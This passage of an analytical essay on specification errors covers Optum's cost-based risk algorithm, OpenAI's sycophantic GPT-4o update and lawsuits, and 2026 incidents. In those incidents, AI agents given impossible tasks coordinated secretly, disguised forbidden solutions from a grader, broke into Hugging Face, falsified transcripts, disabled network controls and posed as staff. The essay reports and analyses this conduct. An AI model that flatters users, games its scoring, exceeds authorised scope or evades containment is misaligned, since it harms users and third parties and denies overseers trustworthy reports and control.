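Both terms fit. "Bias" describes the unequal chances of getting help among equally sick people, and "specification error" describes the cause, which was that the program's written target was cost when the hospital wanted to find need. By the test used earlier for the sphere agent and Amazon's résumé tool, the fault was in the objective, because a prediction that shut out the second patient received a full score under it.

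The name given to the fault affects where a developer looks for a remedy. Someone who hears "racial bias" may check whether the program uses race, but Impact Pro didn't use it. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a guide by Obermeyer's group that separates algorithms that miss the right target for some groups from algorithms "aimed at the wrong target to begin with". The group found the second problem far more often. Its guide also claims that a program that predicts a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs. That seems too strong, given the later finding that leaving out inputs can help, but the advice to look at the target first is sound. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* goes further. It calls the decisive problem a misalignment between target and proxy rather than model bias in the conventional sense, and argues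 that a conventional validity test would have approved cost as the proxy.

UnitedHealth's defence casts doubt on whether this was a "specification error". In Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company says that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". If its makers wanted to predict cost, the objective they wrote was the one they intended, and there was no error. Some developers do want this. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that they may predict costs to reduce total spending, not as a stand-in for need.

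This defence works for the model but not for the application. Impact Pro had no obvious fault as a forecast of spending. The error came from using its forecasts to rank patients by their need for care. Optum can't hold the hospital solely responsible for that step, because Optum itself said the cost model was meant to help select patients for such programs.

On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services and health departments told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. In their letter, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, they called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not".

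### Finding a better target

Obermeyer told Nature that rerunning an algorithm with another variable is easy, but deciding which variable to use is hard. Diagnoses, for example, miss illness in people who have not seen a doctor. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that used age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed someone with diabetes. Its scores underestimated the risk of having diabetes for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The count of chronic conditions in the Obermeyer study may have the same weakness, in which case the real gap in health was wider than the measured gap.

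Even a perfect record of illness wouldn't fully solve the problem. Records show how patients fared under the care they received, while a hospital deciding whom to help wants to know how they would fare under different care. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that better labels therefore can't completely remove the error. In Impact Pro's case, care management may have distorted the target. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), a re-analysis of the study's data, found that cost misidentified patients at quite different rates depending on whether they were enrolled in the care management program. One explanation is that closer supervision leads to more treatment, so an enrolled patient costs more than an equally ill patient outside the program.

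Since no single target is clearly right, some researchers compare several. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) does this with the study's data and considers indexes that weight the targets differently. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) uses a method called AEquity to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as targets. AEquity needed only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, to identify the least biased target, so a developer could run such a check early.

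Asking about the target before building anything takes even less work. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, from 2022, has developers ask at the design stage whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Developers can then act on the answer before release. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a program that predicted how long patients would stay in hospital. The plan was to assign case managers to patients with short predicted stays, to free beds sooner. Patients from poorer areas tended to stay longer, so they would have received less help, and the developers abandoned the program before anyone used it.

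US regulators have mostly told organisations to check for bias without specifying which outcome to check. In early 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare told the private insurers in its Medicare Advantage scheme to make sure an algorithm doesn't perpetuate or worsen bias before they use it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches*. An insurer could comply and still miss a fault like Impact Pro's, because the program's scores looked fair by race when the researchers checked them against cost. That July, New York's financial regulator issued a stricter memo requiring insurers to look for a less biased alternative if a tool affects one group disproportionately, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. But the memo covers underwriting and pricing, so it would not apply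 to a hospital's choice of patients for extra care.

Witnesses at a Senate Finance Committee hearing in February 2024 said that developers should make clear what an algorithm predicts and that the industry should be wary of predictions based on cost, according to *Health Care AI and Drug Prices*, a law firm's summary of the hearing.

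## A chatbot update that rewarded users' approval

Optum chose cost as its target partly because patient records contain no measure of need. Chatbot makers can ask users directly whether a reply was good, and ChatGPT does this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings as a reward in training GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call it sycophancy when a language model agrees with, flatters or validates people too much.

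### What changed in training

OpenAI explained the episode twice. The first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May with more technical detail.

OpenAI updates a model by training it on examples of good replies and then using reinforcement learning. It also used reinforcement learning with GPT-2, but these updates use several reward signals. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed ChatGPT's memory of its users and included some fresher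 training data.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish the weights or describe the primary signal, but an invented example shows how such changes can add up. Someone asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid reply earns 8 − 4w and the flattering reply 5 + 4w, so the flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds 0.375. Suppose three changes each raise w by 0.15, starting from zero. One or two of these changes would leave the candid reply ahead, but all three bring w to 0.45, and training then favours flattery.

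According to OpenAI, the updated model not only complimented users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### What the tests showed

Before release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The group seemed to like the new version, but this was weak evidence because the test measured much the same thing that the training had just rewarded. Checking Impact Pro's predictions against cost had the same weakness.

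The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

People noticed more than the tests revealed. Experienced OpenAI staff talk to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that this model's behaviour felt slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. A news summary, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, says that OpenAI had told testers to focus on tone and style and had not mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI's own accounts don't include this claim. If it is true, the testers' failure to report sycophancy is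 weak evidence about whether they could have detected it.

OpenAI then had to weigh good test results against a few people's impressions, and it released the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

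### Why more approval can leave users worse off

Users' approval is a useful signal because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how an objective that rewards something good can still do harm if it leaves out other good things. In the paper's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine a written objective that covers only J of the attributes (J < L), and the machine gradually increases this objective as far as it can.

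In the simplest case, suppose a chatbot's developer can divide ten units of effort between two attributes, pleasing users (a) and accuracy (b), so that a + b = 10. The true value to users is √a + √b, so each additional unit of either adds less than the one before. The written objective rewards only a.

| Pleasing (a) | Accuracy (b) | True value (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
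| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

A curt chatbot with a = 1 serves users better as the developer makes it more pleasant, up to a = 5. After that, users lose more from falling accuracy than they gain from pleasantness, and past a = 9 they are worse off than at the start. The written objective rises at every step in the table, so a trial that measured only a would find an improvement even at the steps that harm users.

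Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem covers the last row. If the machine settles into a fixed state, every attribute missing from its objective has fallen to its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective, and score higher. The theorem requires only that the objective always increases with the attributes it includes.

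Falling to a minimum need not be a disaster. In the table, it lowers the value by about a fifth from its starting level. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, for any level of value, the possible states that reach it must form a compact set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, a missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. For any level of value, there is then some depth such that, if a missing attribute can fall below that depth, optimisation will eventually push the true value below that level.

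In the square-root example, b can't go below zero, so the loss is limited. Suppose instead that b can be negative, which might represent advice that is worse than none, and that the true value is −e^(−a) − e^(−b). At a = b = 5 the value is about −0.01. At a = 15 and b = −5 it is about −148, and it keeps falling as a rises and b falls.

The paper applies its model to a recommender system, where people care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Designers can measure advertising revenue fairly easily but can hardly measure the community's well-being. When the objective contains only revenue and engagement, total value rises at first and then drops below its starting point. The same happens with every other pair.

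The model fits a chatbot only loosely. A reply can be both kind and accurate, and the two conflict mainly when the truth is unwelcome. Users rate replies lower when they notice errors, so their ratings reflect some of b. OpenAI also used other rewards. The theorems explain how a signal that helps in small amounts can hurt in larger ones, but because of these differences they didn't predict the April failure.

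Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to stop the machine from changing anything its objective leaves out. If the objective correctly weighs the attributes it includes, any increase in its score is then a real improvement. But this requires protecting many things that nobody has listed, and it can rule out useful trades. In the example, keeping b at 9 would keep a at 1.

The other remedy is to revise the objective regularly. The person rewards the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use, watches what happens, then changes the objective or switches the machine off. In the example, the developer would reward a until it reached 5, then stop. This works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. If it may waste resources, the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.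 Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state but requires the assumptions of both.

OpenAI made this kind of revision when it rolled back the update, but only after the update had reached everyone. The company has promised to add a trial phase for volunteers, which should give it more time to react before a faulty objective affects most users.

### How flattery affects people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One dataset held 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

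The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a model that endorsed their behaviour about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the others got one that disapproved. Those with the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people read a single reply about an imagined conflict. Those who read a flattering reply rated themselves 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants nonetheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. Believing that a human rather than an AI had written the reply made no significant difference to how they judged the conflict.

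The study compared a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one. It had no neutral chatbot and no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without AI advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included such a group. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each, drawn from a set of 30 that ranged from investing money to sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had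 expected it to push those choices further apart.

This is probably because even a flattering chatbot tells people things they hadn't considered. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version brought people together less than the ordinary one did, but it did not push them significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

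These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because a flattering adviser can be better than none and still worse than a candid one. The topics also differ, since a chatbot can supply facts about an investment problem but hears only one side of a quarrel.

The two studies' findings about what users want seem to conflict, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Naveed and Fain (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They created four versions of one model by giving it different instructions, then tested each with a simulated user who keeps pressing for a wrong answer.

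| Version | Agreed with users' stated views on a survey of research opinions | Accurate under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to agree and validate | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The fourth version's flattery was milder. About 400 people discussed policy questions or revised emails with one of the versions. They found the accurate one less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but their ratings of the ordinary and flattering versions did not differ significantly. People may dislike being contradicted without wanting ever more praise. If so, approval stops rising once a chatbot is agreeable enough.

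This is a problem for anyone who uses approval as a test, because ratings that penalise the accurate version may not distinguish a model that holds its ground 59.6% of the time from one that does so 8.7% of the time. Each study had around 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small difference, and the accuracy figures come from the simulated test, not from the participants' own conversations. Participants' opinions and the quality of their emails also did not differ detectably between versions, so low accuracy under pressure caused no detectable harm in these tasks.

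Such brief sessions can't show what happens over time, the gap OpenAI admitted in its first account. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family, and were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Given a choice of styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

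Asking users directly about flattery, which a thumbs-up button doesn't do, might help more than better averages of their ratings. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on technical problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot and mostly didn't notice the difference. One participant thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternative ideas because their questions weren't open-ended. But people can recognise flattery when researchers ask about it directly. In tests of *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire that covers uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement, the average ratings of high- and low-sycophancy chatbots were 2.32 standard deviations apart.

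### When an accident becomes negligence

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy before the update, so the model departed from the company's written intention. This makes the update look like a specification error. OpenAI may still have been negligent, because negligence means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm and doesn't require any wish to cause it.

The missing test for sycophancy is stronger evidence of carelessness than the testers' warnings are. "Slightly off" doesn't name a danger, and a company that stopped for every vague impression would release very little. But OpenAI says its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company had a rule against it that no release test checked. In its defence, OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, and it says people had only recently begun using ChatGPT so much for deeply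 personal advice. It also withdrew the update quickly and published an account of its mistakes.

Later lawsuits make much graver claims, but the best-known ones concern GPT-4o in general, not the April update specifically. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that the chatbot encouraged Lines, who has bipolar disorder, in his belief that he was Jesus Christ and supported him in a suicide attempt, which he survived. The alleged events took place in March 2025, about a month before the update. The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but that admission was about the April version. OpenAI's remark about earlier discussions of sycophancy may help Lines more, although the company did not say when they took place.

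The same lawyers allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, overruled his safety team before the model's original release in May 2024 and cut months of safety testing to one week. If this is true, OpenAI knowingly gave up a chance to discover harm, which is worse than misreading a trial. The same firm, Tech Justice Law, repeats the claim in *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), so the second complaint is not independent evidence. Both complaints also quote an employee saying that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe.

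Some plaintiffs allege more than carelessness. Tech Justice Law's *A.Brooks AMENDED OpenAI Complaint* (2025) says that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic, knowing that some users would suffer depression and psychosis. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, call his death the predictable result of "deliberate design choices" (Fortune, 2025). But a company can choose a design deliberately without intending the harm that results. OpenAI chose to reward thumbs-up ratings, for example, but this doesn't show that it wanted the flattery. To prove that the harm was deliberate, plaintiffs would need evidence of what the company expected at the time.

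The Raines may not have to prove it, because they also rely on strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Strict liability generally depends on whether a product was defective, not on how careful its maker was. OpenAI says the boy got around its safety features, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. That would bear on what caused his death, but a court could still ask whether the company should have expected teenagers to try.

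Users' ratings can't measure harm to other people. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), a woman alleges that GPT-4o encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. He may still have been entirely satisfied with GPT-4o's replies.

A lawsuit from October 2026 concerns events long after the rollback. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o planned how she would come off her seizure medication and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. She died in February 2026. OpenAI replied that the case involved an older version, that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT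 Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). Improvements in later models don't show that it was reasonable to keep offering the old one.

The family's lawyers point out that the Model Spec firmly prohibits reproducing copyrighted text but gives less force to its guidance on medical advice. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the protection Wan needed, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The comparison shows that firm limits were possible, but copied text is probably easier to recognise than dangerous advice about a medicine, and a ban on all advice about medicines would also block answers to harmless questions. The allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI has not yet answered them in court. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan died.

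The date of her death matters in judging whether OpenAI took enough care. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good. It could say that it had underestimated the problem before the April update, but that excuse is much weaker for harm in 2026, if the plaintiffs can show that GPT-4o's sycophancy caused the harm.

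## Agents given tasks that could not be done

In July 2026, OpenAI gave many AI agents a cybersecurity test with tasks they could not pass by any permitted method. An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a command line. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had not intended the tasks to be impossible or the agents to attack Hugging Face.

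OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an independent report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They reconstruct events from about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents exchanged. The transcripts include each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Statements about what the agents believed or wanted are based on that text.

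### The task, the instructions and the scorer

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", arbitrary data that serves as proof. Under the instructions, agents could use only this vulnerability and would fail if they took another route. OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' hacking abilities, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and let some agents run for days.

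In many of the tasks, the specified vulnerability can't be used to get the flag. One agent worked out that its target program discarded the faulty code's output, so exploiting that code could not help. Wijk and colleagues explain that the test's developers included such tasks unintentionally, because it can be hard to tell whether a bug is useful to an attacker. The developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22%.

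The two figures don't quite agree. Thirty per cent of 898 is about 269, so if the developers are right, models have "solved" at least 71 impossible tasks. The estimate may be too high, and some models may also have got those flags by a forbidden route. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was right, so it could not have detected this.

With outcome-only scoring of this kind, the test had three different objectives. OpenAI wanted to measure skill at exploiting particular bugs, the instructions were to obtain a flag through one particular bug, and the scorer checked only whether the flag was correct.

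Within hours, the agents found a shortcut that gave the right flag for any task. Submitting those flags would have earned full marks, because the scorer did not read transcripts. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a model would also read each transcript and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way. They therefore looked for a way to make a forbidden solution look permitted, and over the next few days they broke into systems at OpenAI, Hugging Face and elsewhere.

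### Why Hugging Face seemed useful

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. It began launching tens of thousands of them on 7 July, and on 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave a message asking the others for ideas. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the resulting message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Hugging Face stores datasets from cybersecurity tests, and the agents were looking for records of earlier attempts that might reveal how the scorer worked. This was unlikely to succeed, and Wijk and colleagues say that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The agents expected to find something interesting and share it.

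The investigators had an AI model sort the stated motives of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing more than one per agent. By the model's count, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 had a broader interest in shared systems or logins. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records were for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check this sorting carefully.

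Other accounts give a simpler motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI says they tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues' explanation seems more likely, because the agents could already produce the right flags and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. The motive matters for prevention, since better protection for answer keys does little to stop an agent that is trying to find out how its work will be judged.

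The agents also recognised that the attack was out of scope. One noted that the user had authorised an attack on the test's target but not on Hugging Face. In the 10 to 30 transcripts the investigators searched for this, agents often wrote that their behaviour was unintended, and none concluded that the attack was part of the task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

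One agent refused to take part on ethical grounds, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would have meant manipulating a real person. But over 90% of the 533 agents on the board at the height of the attack joined in. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Under Google DeepMind's division of risks, the attack counts as misalignment rather than a mistake, because the agents had information showing that it went against their developer's intent.

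### Faulty tasks and outcome-only scoring

The impossible tasks played a part. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had solved. With 198 unsolved tasks and 700 solved ones, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one, since (0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

Outcome-only scoring makes this worse, because an agent that honestly reports that a task can't be done gets the same score as one that fails. Suppose a flag is worth 1 point. After long effort, an agent estimates an 80% chance that its task is impossible. If the task is possible, further honest work has a 10% chance of success. Cheating has a 5% chance of success. The table shows the expected score of each choice, first under outcome-only scoring and then under a rule that awards 0.2 points for correctly reporting an impossible task.

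| Scoring rule | Keep working honestly | Cheat | Report the task as impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the flag counts | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A correct report earns 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The new rule doesn't make agents give up too early. An agent that has just started might estimate a 25% chance that its task is impossible and a 50% chance of solving it if it is possible. Honest work is then worth 0.375, while a report is worth only 0.05.

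The rule has two weaknesses, and both apply to ExploitGym. First, marking the reports requires knowing which tasks are impossible, and the test's developers could only estimate how many there were. Second, rewarding honesty fails when cheating reliably works. The agents' shortcut would have scored close to 1, far more than 0.2, so the scorer would also have had to check how each agent got its flag, as the agents assumed it did.

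However, faulty tasks are not a sufficient explanation, because an impossible task by itself did not usually lead to a break-in. "Tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, so no more than about 6% of them used the board. If OpenAI spread the agents evenly over the tasks, at least 4,400 had one that no model had ever solved, and most of those agents never used the board, though some may have run out of time first.

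The scoring also does not explain the attack on Hugging Face. The objective had a specification error, because the shortcut would have received full marks. But an agent that could already produce its flag could not raise its score by breaking into Hugging Face.

### Persistence learned in training

An evaluation does not normally change the model it measures, so the agents' readiness to carry out the attack must have come from earlier training. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

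After the incident, OpenAI searched the training records of the models involved and found cases where it had rewarded similar behaviour. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time on a practice social media site. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator rights and changed it, which OpenAI also rewarded.

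Some training tasks were impossible by accident, as they were in ExploitGym. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It kept trying for a long time and eventually attempted to break out through one of the few services it could reach. Four days later, an agent that was missing a file left a note for others: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

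OpenAI says that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. This is the best evidence that the model learned harmful persistence, but it comes only from OpenAI. The independent investigators had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training. StudioMeyer (2026), a software vendor's blog, also cites OpenAI as saying that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met such limits, while a newer one often kept trying.

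OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning allowances were more likely to use the message board. This finding is also weaker than it looks, because an agent that runs for days has more chances to come across the board than one that runs for an hour, even if both are equally persistent.

Persistence at one's own task also can't explain why agents helped each other. They shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores. Some with little time left ran experiments that would almost certainly make them fail, so that others could learn from the result. Many of these agents thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they gave up less by failing. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Other agents helped without expecting to be disqualified.

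OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, since cooperation makes them faster. It believes the models carried this habit over to unapproved channels. In the training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as an agent passing on data it wasn't supposed to share, rose sharply. If OpenAI is right, this is close to goal misgeneralization. Like the sphere agent that kept following its partner, these agents kept cooperating in a test where each was supposed to work alone.

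### Weak containment

Industry critics blame many such incidents on the companies' poor security, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Plenty of evidence supports them in this case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others.

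According to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, then repaired it and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand that agents were coordinating. OpenAI detected suspicious activity again on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. By then, the agents had copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

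Better containment would have protected Hugging Face, and it is probably the quickest thing to fix. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But containment only keeps a hazard from causing harm. Even if they had been perfectly contained, the same agents would still have spent days trying to cheat, and OpenAI's measurement of their skill would have been worthless. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls won't be enough on their own as agents become more capable.

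OpenAI's follow-up experiments suggest that an agent's instructions strongly affect its tendency to break into outside systems. In the original test, the agents had only short, generic standing instructions. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its coding product, which tell agents to stay within bounds, this tendency could fall to less than 1% of its former level.

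This is a preliminary result from the company's own test. Even a hundredfold reduction, if it had applied directly to the 700 attackers, would still have left seven, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others. But the same models behaved far better when someone had written down what they must not do, so OpenAI could have lowered the risk considerably before launching the test.

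### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

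Several questions were outside the investigators' remit, including whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the research model themselves, so they could not repeat the test with, for example, only solvable tasks. That experiment would have helped to separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of the training.

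The records are also incomplete and partly false. The investigators estimate that the records cover slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were all small and obvious, but they may have missed subtler ones. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, probably because something external shut them down, so nobody knows whether they would have reached their goal.

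There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it, the same model that had powered about 5% of the attackers. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but say they can't rule that out. The counts of agents, messages and files are probably roughly right, but the findings about motives deserve more caution.

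OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that came from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents' actions "were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company regards the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

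Most of this fits the evidence, and the causes are compatible, since removing any one of them might have prevented the attack. The word "outlier" is harder to accept, because OpenAI itself says that with so many training tasks, it is difficult to make sure each can be solved as intended. Agents will therefore keep encountering impossible tasks, and developers have to plan for how the agents respond.

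### An impossible task set on purpose

Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested this response in October 2026. It asked agents to find the official answers to ten nonexistent problems, supposedly from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the agents' instructions repeatedly told them never to stop or give up.

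On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website for administrators' logins and private test records. Epoch noticed and opened a channel for agents to write to its staff. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the channel received 487 messages in three hours, some from agents posing as Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs learned what had happened from the transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

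The two organisations agreed to continue testing on a copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents recognised that it was a copy and returned to the real one. From 26 October Epoch knowingly took part in further tests, and agents again tried to break in. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events and says that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November.

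Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch has not independently confirmed this, so the result is only tentative evidence about Google's model in particular.

If the identification is correct, the experiment weakens the idea that what happened in July was an outlier. The agents came from a different company, and their task, looking up mathematical answers, involved no hacking. The model's built-in safeguards were on. The agents still set up their own message board, as OpenAI's had done. When Trajectory Labs cut off the network entirely, the agents tried to disable a fake control that seemed to be blocking the connection, and succeeded in all three complete runs. Cutting off the network protected Epoch's website, but the agents were still trying to do the same thing.

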